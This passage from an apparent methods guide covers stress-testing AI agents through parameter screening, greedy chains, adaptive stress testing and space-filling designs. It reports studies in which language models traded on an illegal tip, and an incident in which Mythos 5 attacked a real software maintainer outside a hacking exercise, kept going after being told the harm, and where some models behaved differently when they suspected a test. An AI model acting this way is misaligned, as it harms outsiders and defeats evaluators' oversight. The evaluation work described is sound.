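As before, adding the effects predicts a weighted damage of 13, so the check catches the flip at a cost of 10 but misses it at 14. At a cost of 0.1, the check raises a false alarm because addition predicts that lowering w and p together will reduce the weighted damage to an impossible −3. The actual weighted damage can't fall below 0.2.

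The check is exact when a tester takes the facts as given and varies only the weights on separate outcomes. Expected utility is linear in those weights, so the loss from changing any number of them together equals the sum of the losses from changing each one alone. With more than two options, the tester should add up the losses against each rival separately, because two changes may both favour a rival that neither change alone brings into second place.

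A cautious tester can also make a 22nd run, with every parameter at the value that hurt most on its own. For the barrier, this run flips the decision at both 10 and 14. It takes so little work that there's hardly a reason to skip it, even when the sum looks safe. But it tests only one corner out of 1,024, and the earlier runs don't show which way to push a parameter that had no effect on its own.

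With an agent that reveals only its choice, the tester would need an estimate of the margin before doing any of this arithmetic.

### Starting again from other settings

In 1991 the statistician Max Morris proposed a way to repeat the one-at-a-time test from many starting points across the box. With every parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the elementary effect of parameter i at setting x is

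EEᵢ(x) = [M(x + Δeᵢ) − M(x)] / Δ

where Δ is a fixed step, such as 2/3, and eᵢ means that only parameter i moves. The tester picks a random starting setting on a grid and moves each parameter once, in random order, keeping each change while making the next instead of resetting it. Every run in the middle then serves two comparisons. One pass takes d + 1 runs and gives one effect for each parameter, so r passes take r(d + 1). Ten passes over the barrier's ten parameters take 110 runs.

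Two numbers summarise the results for each parameter. The mean absolute effect measures how much the parameter matters. It uses absolute values because positive and negative effects in different parts of the box could otherwise cancel out. The spread, the standard deviation of the signed effects, measures how much the effect depends on the starting point.

The barrier's formula gives these numbers directly. Moving w across its whole range changes the margin by −160p, which is −1.6 at the lowest surge probability, −8 at the baseline and −14.4 at the highest. Moving p across its whole range changes the margin by −8w, which also runs from −1.6 to −14.4. On a grid with four evenly spaced values for each parameter, w and p each have an expected mean absolute effect of 8 and a spread of about 4.8. Both measures are zero for the other eight parameters.

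A spread that large would give the tester a reason not to rely on the additive check, which left a margin of only 1 at a closing cost of 14. But the tester could not tell from the spread whether the effects vary because w and p interact or because the margin curves, as it would if it fell with the square of w and did not depend on p. A tester who has kept the individual effects can plot those of w against p and see a straight line, which the two summary numbers don't show.

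Morris designed the method to rank parameters, but its passes also reach flips that tests from the baseline can't. At a cost of 14, only one of the grid's 16 combinations of w and p flips the decision, the one with both at the top of their ranges. Each pass has a 3 in 16 chance of visiting it, so ten passes find it about 87% of the time. The grid makes this flip easier to find because a quarter of each parameter's grid values are at the top of its range. A setting drawn evenly from the whole box flips the decision only 1.2% of the time. The chance of finding a flip falls quickly as the flip requires more parameters. If four had to be at the top together, a single pass would find the flip about one time in fifty.

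For a language-model agent that answers only "wait" or "close", most elementary effects would be zero. The tester could instead measure how often the agent closes the barrier across repeated samples, but each grid point would then need many samples.

### Rewording one feature at a time

The insider-trading tests in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* changed one feature of a prompt at a time. In the prompt, an AI trading agent has an illegal tip and must decide whether to use it. The tests varied seven features separately: the names of the AI, the company, the manager and the stock, the names of the tools, the formatting, and the wording. Two more sets of variants combined changes, one changing tool names and wording together and the other changing everything at once. Each model answered each variant 300 times.

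None of these changes affected the facts of the decision, so a good decision-maker would have ignored them all, but four of the seven models did not. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of insider trading varied the most, from 0% to 88.7%, and each of the nine sets changed it by more than chance would explain. The gap between the highest and lowest rate was about 71 percentage points for both Mistral Small and DeepSeek V3.1, and 49 for Qwen3 235B.

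The researchers changed most features one at a time, so they could rank them using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over the four models, it was above 0.53 for wording, between 0.20 and 0.25 for the company name and the formatting, and between 0.11 and 0.16 for the rest. The ranking partly reflects how much text each change replaced, since a new company name alters a few words and a paraphrase alters most of them. For DeepSeek, rewriting everything produced the same 49.5-point range as changing the wording alone, which suggests that wording accounted for most of the variation. However, the full rewrites used different sentences, so the comparison can't show whether the features interact.

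Two sets of 300 runs of an identical prompt gave rates that differed by 3 to 10 points. If a tester changed the manager's name and the rate moved by five points, they could not tell whether the name had caused the change.

The other three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never traded on the tip in 27,000 altered trials. They may have a firm disposition against it, or they may have recognised a scenario that had been public since 2023. The rewordings can't settle which, because every variant keeps the scenario's structure. The ball and the box have the same weakness, since thousands of small departures from one baseline are weak evidence of what a model would do in a different scenario.

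The main experiments in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* included changes that should matter. In one scenario, an agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and the price rises over five levels from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Changing the price alone flipped Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision, with the model recommending the upgrade in 96% of samples at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 became less likely to recommend it up to the fourth level, then more likely again at the fifth, so testing only the lowest and highest prices would have missed the low point. Such reversals were uncommon, accounting for more than about a tenth of the movement in only 5 of 27 pairings of a model with a scenario. Adding a middle value for each parameter would still be a reasonable precaution with a language model, and for ten parameters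 it increases the number of settings to test from 21 to 31.

### A library of single changes for groups of agents

Bin Tareaf built a library of changes for groups of agents that play economic and coordination games. Each one alters a single factor and leaves the rest at the baseline. Some present the same information in another form, for example by listing the two available actions in the opposite order. Others change the content, for example by giving the agents a self-interested personality or telling them to reason step by step. Twelve models with downloadable weights played five games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which 24 agents try to settle on a shared name.

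Changes of content shifted the group's behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons, and changes of form did so in 8 of 71. A tester would want roughly this pattern, but some of the eight shifts were severe. Swapping the order of the two actions cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in groups of Qwen3-14B agents. Putting the agents' personalities in a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of Phi-3 groups that agreed on a name from 90% to zero. Each altered version had only ten runs, against 30 at the baseline, and the analysis corrected for the large number of comparisons. It could therefore have missed smaller shifts, so 8 of 71 is better read as a minimum.

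Changing the assumptions in a library one at a time will miss any assumption the library leaves out. In the naming game, the original library had no entry for the order of the candidate names. Every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and the groups seemed to agree without negotiating. After reading transcripts, Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own random order. With seven of the eight models tested this way, groups still agreed every time but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. With the eighth, they agreed in two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long.

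Another of Bin Tareaf's experiments shows the benefit of testing many values of one parameter. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf presented responders with nine fixed offers from 10 to 50, first under the normal rules and then under rules that gave the responder 40 points for rejecting. Under the second rules, a responder maximizing its points should reject any offer below 40.

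Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group with special training in reasoning, had its threshold there. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the usual human one in the ordinary game. A tester who used only the lowest and highest offers couldn't have told the two models apart. The tester also couldn't have relied on the agents to produce informative offers. In the original games, where each model played both roles, seven of the nine models never faced an offer between 30 and 40, the range in which the human habit and the new payoffs lead to different choices.

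### Replays of a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models on a hacking exercise when one of them, Anthropic's Mythos 5, targeted people outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 23 October 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

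In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested which facts would have stopped the attack by replaying it in a simulation without internet access. Each replay began from the model's summary of its work so far. The researchers wrote 16 clarifications to add to that summary, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. They inserted random sets of 0, 2, 4 and so on up to all 16, with 25 runs per set size.

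Most of the clarifications concern one assumption, whether the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, so adding more of them is much like moving a single world-state parameter further from its baseline. This is still not one-at-a-time testing, and the effect can't be attributed to any particular clarification because the results are averages over random sets.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Testing them one at a time would have taken 17 settings and probably found no flip either, but it would not have shown whether they worked in combination. Some of the clarifications removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as evidence that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 still attacked, so those details can't have been essential to its decision.

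In one comparison, Järviniemi and colleagues changed only one thing. They took the summary with all 16 clarifications and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which stated that the maintainers were real and out of scope. Attacks fell from 25 of 25 runs to 3 of 25. The added section clearly caused the decision to flip in most runs, but the result does not establish that it would have worked on a summary without the clarifications.

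They also asked the model about the situation in separate queries to check whether the edits had registered. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour had not changed. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm. Only three showed a clear mismatch when the question was whether the maintainer was real. A tester who uses such questions to confirm that an edit worked should ask more than one.

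An assumption set by the tester can also change during a run. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although all 16 clarifications were still in its summary. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this change. Järviniemi and colleagues had another model judge what Mythos 5 had seen during the 25 runs, and that model found evidence for a link between the maintainer and the exercise in one run and evidence against it in 18. Similarly, a barrier agent that reads a 9% surge probability at the start of the night might be acting on a lower one by midnight. The tester can check for this by copying the run at several points and asking the agent in each copy for its current estimate.

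Some models may also have changed their behaviour because they recognised a test. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it reasoned more often that the researchers might be testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it suspected a simulation so often. An edit meant to change one fact can therefore also change whether the agent believes its actions are real. Control edits can help separate the effects of these two changes.

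## Building a chain of changes step by step

In one-at-a-time testing, the tester resets each parameter before changing the next, even if the change brought a flip closer. In a greedy chain, the tester changes one parameter, keeps the change if the margin shrinks, undoes it if not, and then tries the next parameter. Engineers call this adaptive one-factor-at-a-time experimentation. Morris's passes also build on the last setting, but they keep every change because their purpose is to measure effects.

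### Both barrier flips in 21 runs

Suppose the tester begins with w and then turns to p, trying the low end of each range before the high end.

| Run | w | p | Margin, cost 10 | Margin, cost 14 | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 5 | 9 | Records the baseline |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 9 | 13 | Undoes the change |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | Keeps the change |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 8.2 | 12.2 | Undoes the change |
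| 5 | 1.8 | 0.09 | −6.2 | −2.2 | Stops at the flip |

Changing the other eight parameters never moves the margin, so the tester undoes those changes. With all ten parameters in the list, the chain takes at most 21 runs, as many as the one-at-a-time test that found nothing. If the tester takes the parameters in random order, the decision flips at about run 16 on average.

The chain works at a cost of 14 because it measures the effect of p with w already at 1.8, where raising p reduces the margin by 7.2 instead of 4. In the version where closing costs 0.1 and the AI closes at the baseline, adding up the single effects wrongly predicted a flip. The chain lowers w, then p, and ends at a margin of 0.1, so it correctly finds no flip.

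For the barrier, the chain is hardly better than testing parameters one at a time and then doing a final run with every parameter at its worst value, which finds the same two flips in 22 runs. The chain has a real advantage when one parameter matters only after another has changed. For example, the number of waiting ships makes no difference while the weight on their delays is zero. Suppose a planner closes the barrier by a margin of 5, and the weight on each ship's delay, which counts against closing, could be as high as 0.5. With two ships waiting, raising the weight alone lowers the margin to 4. The final run would leave the number of ships at two, because changing that number alone had no effect. A chain that raises the weight first will then find that 20 ships lower the margin to −5, which flips the decision.

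If the number of ships comes first, however, changing it has no effect, so the chain undoes the change and ends at 4. A second pass through the list would find the flip, but it would take up to 20 more runs. The order of the list therefore affects the result, even though the flip doesn't depend on which change came first.

### How chains compare with orthogonal arrays

Statisticians usually advise against changing one factor at a time. Foster (2009), in *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*, lists four common objections: the method needs more runs for the same precision, can't estimate some interactions, gives conclusions that don't generalise, and can miss the best setting. The usual alternative is an orthogonal array, a fixed plan of runs in which every factor takes each of its values equally often. For seven factors with two values each, an array and a chain both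 need eight runs, but the array's estimate of each effect has a quarter of the variance because every run contributes to every estimate.

Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003), in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, compared the final settings that the two methods lead to. They collected data on 66 responses, such as surface roughness, from 27 engineering experiments that had tested every combination of their factors. The experiments covered processes such as welding and plasma spraying. With results for every combination, they could simulate either method by looking up each run in the published data and adding a chosen amount of random error. They simulated each method 1,000 times at every level of error. A method scored 0% if its final setting was no better than the average of all settings and 100% if it was the best one.

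| Share of variation due to interactions | Chain, no error | Array, no error | Chain, error as large as the effects | Array, error as large as the effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 100% | 99% | 69% | 75% |
| 10–25% | 96% | 90% | 64% | 70% |
| 25–50% | 86% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Over 50% | 80% | 39% | 59% | 35% |

The chain tended to do better than the array when random error was less than a quarter of the factors' effects, or when interactions made up more than a quarter of the variation. The array did better when there was a lot of error and little interaction.

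One of the experiments, which aimed to spray a ceramic coating with few pores, shows why interactions favour the chain. Firing the spray gun less often reduced porosity when averaged over the settings of the other three factors, but firing it more often was better when those factors were at their best values. Because the array relies on averages, without random error it always led to the lower frequency and a porosity of about 2.15%. The chain measures each effect at the setting it has reached. In some orders it led to the best coating, with a porosity of 1.02%, and its average was 1.5%.

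These results favour the chain for testing a planner that always gives the same answer at the same setting, because such a planner has no random error. But a language-model agent's answers vary between samples. Foster says one-factor methods need effects three or four times as large as the noise, and a tester may need many samples at each setting to reach that ratio.

The comparison has limits as a guide to stress testing. None of the experiments had more than six factors, and Frey and colleagues warn against applying the numbers to larger systems. Their score also measures average improvement, while a flip requires the margin to fall below zero, and 80% of the way may not be far enough. Finally, they judged the array only by the setting it recommended at the end, but in a stress test any of the array's own runs could flip the decision.

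They observed that most of a chain's improvement comes in the first half of its runs, so stopping early loses little. They also observed that the chain may do better if the tester puts the factors with the largest effects first. The tester can also follow a chain with a conventional design. Foster found that about a fifth of a chain's runs could be reused in a follow-up design that covers a fraction of all the combinations.

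### When the margin leads away from the flip

A greedy chain fails if the first steps towards a flip make the margin larger. Let a and b be two parameters that run from −1 to 1, with the baseline at 0, and let the margin be

M = 1 + 0.2a + 0.2b − 2.4 · max(0, a) · max(0, b)

A margin like this could arise in a town with two drainage pumps. Here a and b are the amounts by which the operators cut the power to each pump, with negative values meaning extra power. Cutting power to one pump makes waiting slightly cheaper, as long as the other can handle the water. If both are off, waiting is disastrous because a surge floods the town.

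The baseline margin is 1. Setting a to 1 raises it to 1.2 and setting a to −1 lowers it to 0.8, so the chain keeps a = −1. Setting b to −1 then lowers the margin to 0.6. The chain stops at (−1, −1), and a second pass won't help, since changing either parameter to 1 raises the margin to 1. The decision flips at the opposite corner, (1, 1), where the margin is −1.

One-at-a-time testing fails the same way. It would record −1 as the worst value for each parameter, and its extra run would test the corner where the chain stopped.

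### Restarts and random walks

The simplest remedy is to start more chains from random settings. A chain that changes a first moves it to 1 if b starts above 1/6, and then moves b to 1 too. The same holds with a and b swapped. About 42% of random starting points lead to the flip, so at least one of five chains reaches it 93% of the time. For a model with ten parameters, five chains take up to 105 runs.

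Flips fill 3.2% of this square, so 105 settings picked at random would find one 97% of the time, and the chains have no advantage. Chains help when flips are harder to find. With 1.5 in place of 2.4 in the formula, the margin at (1, 1) is −0.1 and flips fill less than 0.1% of the square. Five chains still find the flip 90% of the time, while 105 random settings find it 8% of the time. Restarting works here because the margin slopes down towards the flip from more than a third of the square.

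For very rare failures, engineers use chains that take random steps. The best-known method is subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001. It works in stages:

1. Draw a large number of settings at random, say 1,000, and compute the margin at each.
2. Keep the 100 with the smallest margins, and make the largest margin among them the threshold.
3. Start a random walk from each of the 100. Each step proposes a small change, which the walk accepts only if the margin stays at or below the threshold. A second rule makes it accept unlikely settings less often, so that the walk visits settings in proportion to their probability.
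4. When there are 1,000 settings again, set a new, lower threshold from the smallest tenth, and repeat until the threshold reaches zero.

A walk can move to a setting with a larger margin than its last one, as long as the margin stays under the threshold, so it doesn't get stuck as easily as a greedy chain. In the pump example, some walks start near (−1, −1) and others start nearer to (1, 1). The margin near (−1, −1) never falls below 0.6, so once the threshold drops below 0.6, only the walks nearer to (1, 1) continue.

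Each stage cuts the probability by a factor of ten, so finding flips with a probability of one in a million takes about six stages. The first stage needs 1,000 runs and each later one needs 900, for a total of 5,500. Random sampling would need a million runs on average to produce one flip. Subset simulation would be unnecessary for the barrier, because at a cost of 14, the 1,000 settings in the first stage would already include about 12 flips.

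The estimate can be wrong if the first stage contains no settings that lead toward one of the flips, because the later walks start only from settings the method kept. Sequential Monte Carlo, a closely related family of methods, works with paths through time instead of fixed settings. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes copying the simulated paths that cross successive levels on the way to a network failure, so that the computation concentrates on them.

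### When only the choice is visible

Building any of these chains requires a margin, a measure of how close the AI is to switching its decision. If the barrier's AI answers only "wait" or "close", no single change alters its answer, so the tester can't tell which changes to keep.

The tester could keep every change regardless of its result, moving each parameter to a randomly chosen end of its range. After ten changes, there is a one in four chance that w and p are both high. Setting all ten parameters at random in a single run gives the same chance, so the intermediate steps add little without a margin.

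*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Many testing methods look for failures by searching for situations where the agent earns less reward. But a well-trained agent earns a high reward almost everywhere, so these methods have little to guide them. In Cart Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful test earns exactly the same reward.

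Lin and colleagues instead use knowledge of the task. For each parameter, the tester names the value that should make the task hardest, such as a high starting speed for the cart. The method tests near those values first but still spreads its test cases over the whole range, because an agent can pass a difficult test and fail an easier one. They report that this cut the effort needed to find the first failure by more than half compared with random testing. Someone testing the barrier could similarly start with a high weight on flood damage and a high surge probability, since both should favour closing.

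Another option is to train a second model to predict failures and use its predictions to guide the chain. *DreamTest* (2026) does this with a model that predicts how an episode will unfold from a given starting configuration. The paper identifies two ways such searches can look better than they are. The recorded failures may come from before the agent finished training, and a search that starts from known failures may find the same ones again. *DreamTest* therefore reruns each configuration on the final agent and counts only new failures.

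With a language model, a margin estimated from the agent's stated probability can guide the chain, but the chain will be only as good as that estimate.

### Adaptive stress testing

A more elaborate approach, adaptive stress testing, trains a program called the adversary to choose changes that try to make the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, model the search as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. The state is the condition of a simulator that contains both the system and its surroundings. At each time step the adversary picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn, and the simulator moves to the next state.

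The adversary's reward has three parts. The adversary receives a fixed bonus if the simulation ends in a failure. If the simulation ends without one, the adversary receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the system came to failing. On every earlier step it receives log p, where p is the probability (or probability density) of the disturbance it chose. Probabilities multiply along a path, so their logarithms add, and the total reward is highest for the most likely path to a failure.

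For the barrier, each hour of the night could be a step and each disturbance a revised forecast. Suppose that two revisions, each with a probability of 0.1, would make the AI close the barrier, and so would one jump with a probability of 0.001. The two revisions score 2 × log 0.1, or about −4.6, and the jump scores about −6.9, so the adversary prefers the two revisions. Without the log-probability term, a search could fill its report with storms that no forecaster would expect.

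Lee and colleagues look for the best path with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of the disturbances it has tried. Each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the root, follow the branch with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average reward from that branch so far, N counts the visits to the current point, n counts the visits to the branch, and c sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried.
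2. On reaching a point that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. Finish the simulation with random disturbances.
4. Use the total reward to update Q for every branch along the path.

There are infinitely many possible gusts and turns, so a rule also limits how quickly the search adds new branches. With Lee and colleagues' settings, a point has about 25 branches after 100 visits. They also devised a way to search a simulator whose internal state they couldn't read. The adversary chooses the random number generator's seed at each step, and replaying the same seeds returns the simulator to the same state.

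They used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about other aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. In 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, the method found 18 in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The other 82 may have been safe, or the search may have missed a failure. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found no failures. In encounters with three aircraft, some of the failures came from conflicting messages that led the system to give all three the same climb rate. The developers already knew this could happen.

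An extension of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary when only one of them fails. A tester could use it to look for conditions under which an updated barrier AI changes its decision but the old version does not.

The miss distance serves the same purpose here as the margin in a greedy chain. If no such measure exists, Lee and colleagues suggest a large fixed penalty, but then a near miss gets the same penalty as an uneventful run.

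### A search over a language model's prompts

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) adapted this method to language models that drive a simulated car. At each moment, the model reads a description of the traffic and chooses to change lanes, speed up, slow down or carry on. The researchers froze the traffic at one moment and let the adversary alter the prompt using nine possible actions: ask for a cautious or an aggressive driving style, remove one of four kinds of sensor reading, remove the worked examples, add noise to the readings, or shuffle the order of the details.

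A prompt has one of two styles and one of 15 possible sets of sensor readings, since at least one kind of reading has to remain. The examples, the noise and the shuffling can each be on or off, which makes 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 settings. With five answers per setting and 20 traffic scenarios, testing them all takes 24,000 answers for each model. Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the cost at $100 or more and looked for a way to avoid most of it.

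They compared a near-complete search with two smaller ones, each covering about 60 settings, or a quarter of the total. One stopped after five changes and the other could make up to seven. In most searches, the adversary's reward for a change was the increase in the variety of the model's five answers. For each of their two measures of variety, the table gives the share of visited settings at which the model gave more than two different answers, averaged over the models and scenarios.

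| Search | Share, action diversity | Share, entropy | Such settings found per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete | 45% | 46% | 105–106 |
| Quarter, up to seven changes | 45% | 45% | 26 |
| Quarter, up to five changes | 43% | 47% | 26–28 |

Chakraborty and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that partial searches are efficient and can match what the near-complete search reveals about a model. Testing a quarter of the settings is enough to estimate how often a model gives varied answers, but a random quarter would be enough too. If 45% of all settings produce varied answers, 60 settings picked at random should contain about 27 of them, and the guided searches found 26 to 28. An effective search would have found a clearly higher share than the near-complete one.

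Guidance should matter most for Qwen, the model with the fewest such settings. A random quarter would contain about 14 of them. Three of the four guided searches found between 10 and 12, and the fourth found 17. The searches may still have been better than chance at finding the single worst setting in each scenario, which these averages wouldn't show.

The results were also uneven when the researchers used the search trees to predict when a model would waver in new traffic. They scored the predictions on a scale where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. For Llama, the near-complete search scored 63 and the two smaller ones scored 88 and 45. For Qwen, the near-complete search scored highest, at 85, and the smaller ones scored 73 and 69.

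The structure of the problem may explain why a tree search gained so little. Each reward is the difference between the variety after a change and the variety before it, so the rewards along a path add up to the variety at its last setting. The path itself makes no difference. Once the adversary has picked a style, it can make the other six changes of a full path in 720 different orders, all of which lead to the same setting. The researchers stored the model's answers so that they paid for each setting only once, but the search is still arranging 240 settings as if they were sequences. (The order of the details inside the prompt is another matter. Shuffling it greatly increased how often the models changed their decisions.)

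Rewarding variety also leads the adversary towards settings where the model is undecided, which may not be flips. If the model answers "speed up" five times at the baseline and "slow down" five times after a change, the decision has flipped, but neither setting has any variety. For Llama, the researchers found more of these confident changes with a third kind of reward, given when the model's choices worked out badly. Someone looking for flips could instead reward the share of answers that differ from the baseline choice.

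The models in these searches were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The most capable was also the steadiest, so the 45% is weak evidence about the agents that companies use now. Newer work on agents chooses its changes in other ways. *StressWeb* (2026) changes what web-browsing agents see, what an action means, or how reliably an action works, then has the agents repeat a task with the same instructions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) identifies the assumptions that an agent's successful runs in a computer terminal relied on, then breaks those assumptions.

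That second idea helps the tester choose the next change when there is no visible margin. If a barrier agent keeps checking one tide gauge before it decides, the tester can change that gauge's reading next. This works less well if the tester relies on the agent's stated reasons. For example, Mythos 5 kept attacking after Järviniemi and colleagues removed details it had cited as evidence.

### Guided search against random testing

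Whether guidance is worth the extra computation depends on the task. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave five guided methods and random testing 12 hours each to make trained agents crash. Guided methods of this kind, known as fuzzers, often build a chain by altering an earlier test case, keeping the promising results and altering those again. The most successful was MDPFuzz, which does little computation between tests. CureFuzz does more computation between tests than MDPFuzz. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, designed it to look for unfamiliar situations. It measures novelty by a neural network's prediction errors over the whole sequence of states.

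| Task | Parameters varied | Crashes, random testing | Crashes, MDPFuzz | Crashes, CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 1 | 5,731 | 5,861 | 1,045 |
| Walking on two legs | 15 | 8,026 | 11,945 | 1,000 |
| Driving in a city | 63 | 157 | 291 | 140 |

Only MDPFuzz beat random testing on the first two tasks, where the other methods spent too much time between tests. In the driving task, three of the five methods beat random testing. MDPFuzz's advantage grew from 2% to 49% to 85% as the number of parameters rose, though the tasks also differ in many other ways. Its results in the driving task varied widely over five repetitions.

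The CureFuzz paper, by He and colleagues, had reported that CureFuzz found far more crashes than the best earlier method. In this comparison, it found fewer than random testing on every task. But in the driving task, its crashes came from the widest range of starting conditions. MDPFuzz's crashes there fell into only two kinds of behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. Once a chain has produced one flip, it tends to produce similar ones. After the first few flips, a tester who wants to know which other assumptions matter should start a new chain from a different starting point.

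All these methods change only how an episode starts. Once the agent is moving, they leave the simulation alone.

### When the order of events matters

The order of the changes matters when they are events that the AI reacts to, but not when the tester writes all the assumptions into one prompt or decision model. Suppose a gate jams at eight o'clock and the forecast worsens at nine. The AI then tries to close the barrier and can't. If the forecast worsens first, the barrier is already closed when the gate jams. A list of changed parameters would be the same in both cases.

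Searching over sequences takes a lot of computation because the number of sequences grows quickly with their length. If any of four events can happen in each hour of a ten-hour night, there are more than a million possible sequences. Lee and colleagues designed adaptive stress testing for this kind of problem. It uses a tree search, which can drop an unpromising beginning without trying all its endings.

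Researchers still use the method. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adopts the same formulation for ships. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies it to the planning software of a commercial self-driving car. Each test adds a sequence of small errors to the car's sensor readings, one per time step, to find the most likely sequences that end in a collision. Random errors rarely cause a collision, because a reliable planner fails only on a small set of unlikely sequences. The search therefore penalizes the adversary after each safe drive, based on the shortest distance between the car and any other vehicle.

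The same study also uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to generate new examples by removing noise. The model generates sequences of sensor errors, and the researchers discard those that leave the car too safe and retrain the model on the rest. Each round produces more dangerous sequences than the last, much as subset simulation lowers its threshold from stage to stage. In both searches, the researchers treat the planner as a black box, so they don't have to modify it. They note that the search method may affect which kinds of failure turn up, which is a reason to try more than one.

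When a search finds a sequence that flips the decision, the tester should replay the events in other orders. Three events have only six possible orders. If the decision flips in all six, the order doesn't matter and the tester can treat the events as a set of changed parameters, which leaves far fewer combinations to search. If it flips in only one, the report should give the sequence and its timing, because anyone who later sets the same three facts at once may see no flip.

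## Spreading test points across the whole space

A space-filling design gives every parameter a new value in each run. In the flood barrier case, some runs set both w and p high, even if the tester suspects neither. No run depends on an earlier result, so the tester can launch them all at once and needs to see only the AI's choice, not its margin. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, recommend collecting data from every region when nobody knows beforehand what kind of model will fit the results.

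### Four ways to place the points

The simplest design is a random sample, in which a computer draws each parameter independently from its range. Random draws leave gaps and clusters. For example, ten random runs have a 35% chance of leaving the top tenth of w's range empty.

A Latin hypercube prevents such gaps for each parameter taken alone. For n runs, the tester cuts every range into n equal strips, writes the numbers 1 to n in a column for each parameter, and shuffles each column separately. Each row is then a run, and each number in it is the strip that the parameter's value comes from. The table shows a five-run design for w and p, with every value in the middle of its strip.

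| Run | Strip of w | Strip of p | w | p | Weighted expected damage | Choice, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.32 | 0.082 | 10.8 | Close (flip) |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.050 | 1.8 | Wait |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.64 | 0.034 | 5.6 | Wait |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.68 | 0.066 | 4.5 | Wait |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.018 | 1.8 | Wait |

Each fifth of w's range gets exactly one run, and so does each fifth of p's. Run 1 happens to pair a high w with a high p, which flips the decision at a closing cost of 10. There are 120 ways to pair the two columns, and 55% of them produce a flip at that cost. None produces one at a cost of 14, because the highest values in the design, 1.64 and 0.082, give a weighted damage of only 13.4. It is safer to draw a random value within each strip. With every range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, Deng and colleagues' formula for run i and parameter j is

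xᵢⱼ = (lᵢⱼ − uᵢⱼ) / n

where lᵢⱼ is the strip number and uᵢⱼ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Shuffling can also spread the points badly. If the column for p ends up in the opposite order to the column for w, all the points lie on one diagonal of the square and no run has both parameters high, even though each column is still even. Deng and colleagues warn that the points in random Latin hypercubes often cluster along diagonals.

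A maximin design avoids clusters by making the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible. One way to build one is to start with a Latin hypercube, swap two entries in a column, keep the swap if the smallest distance grows, and repeat. In the table, runs 2 and 4 are the closest pair. Swapping the values of p in runs 1 and 4 raises the smallest distance from 1.4 strip widths to 2.2. But the swap also removes the flip, because run 1 now has a p of 0.066 and a weighted damage of 8.7. With so few runs, finding a flip depends more on luck than on how evenly the points are spread.

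The fourth design is the Sobol' sequence, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol' introduced in 1967. For one parameter, the tester writes the run number in binary and puts its digits in reverse order after the point. Run 1 becomes 0.1 in binary, which is a half. Run 2 is 10 in binary and becomes 0.01, a quarter, and run 3 is 11 and becomes 0.11, three quarters. Each new value falls in a gap between the earlier ones. Every other parameter combines the same binary digits by its own fixed rule, so that the columns don't rise and fall together. The tester can extend the sequence at any time, whereas the strips of a Latin hypercube depend on the planned number of runs. The points are spread most evenly when their total is a power of two. If w and p take the first two columns, one of the first eight points has w at 1.6 and p at 0.08, which flips the decision at a cost of 10.

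### How many random points find a flip

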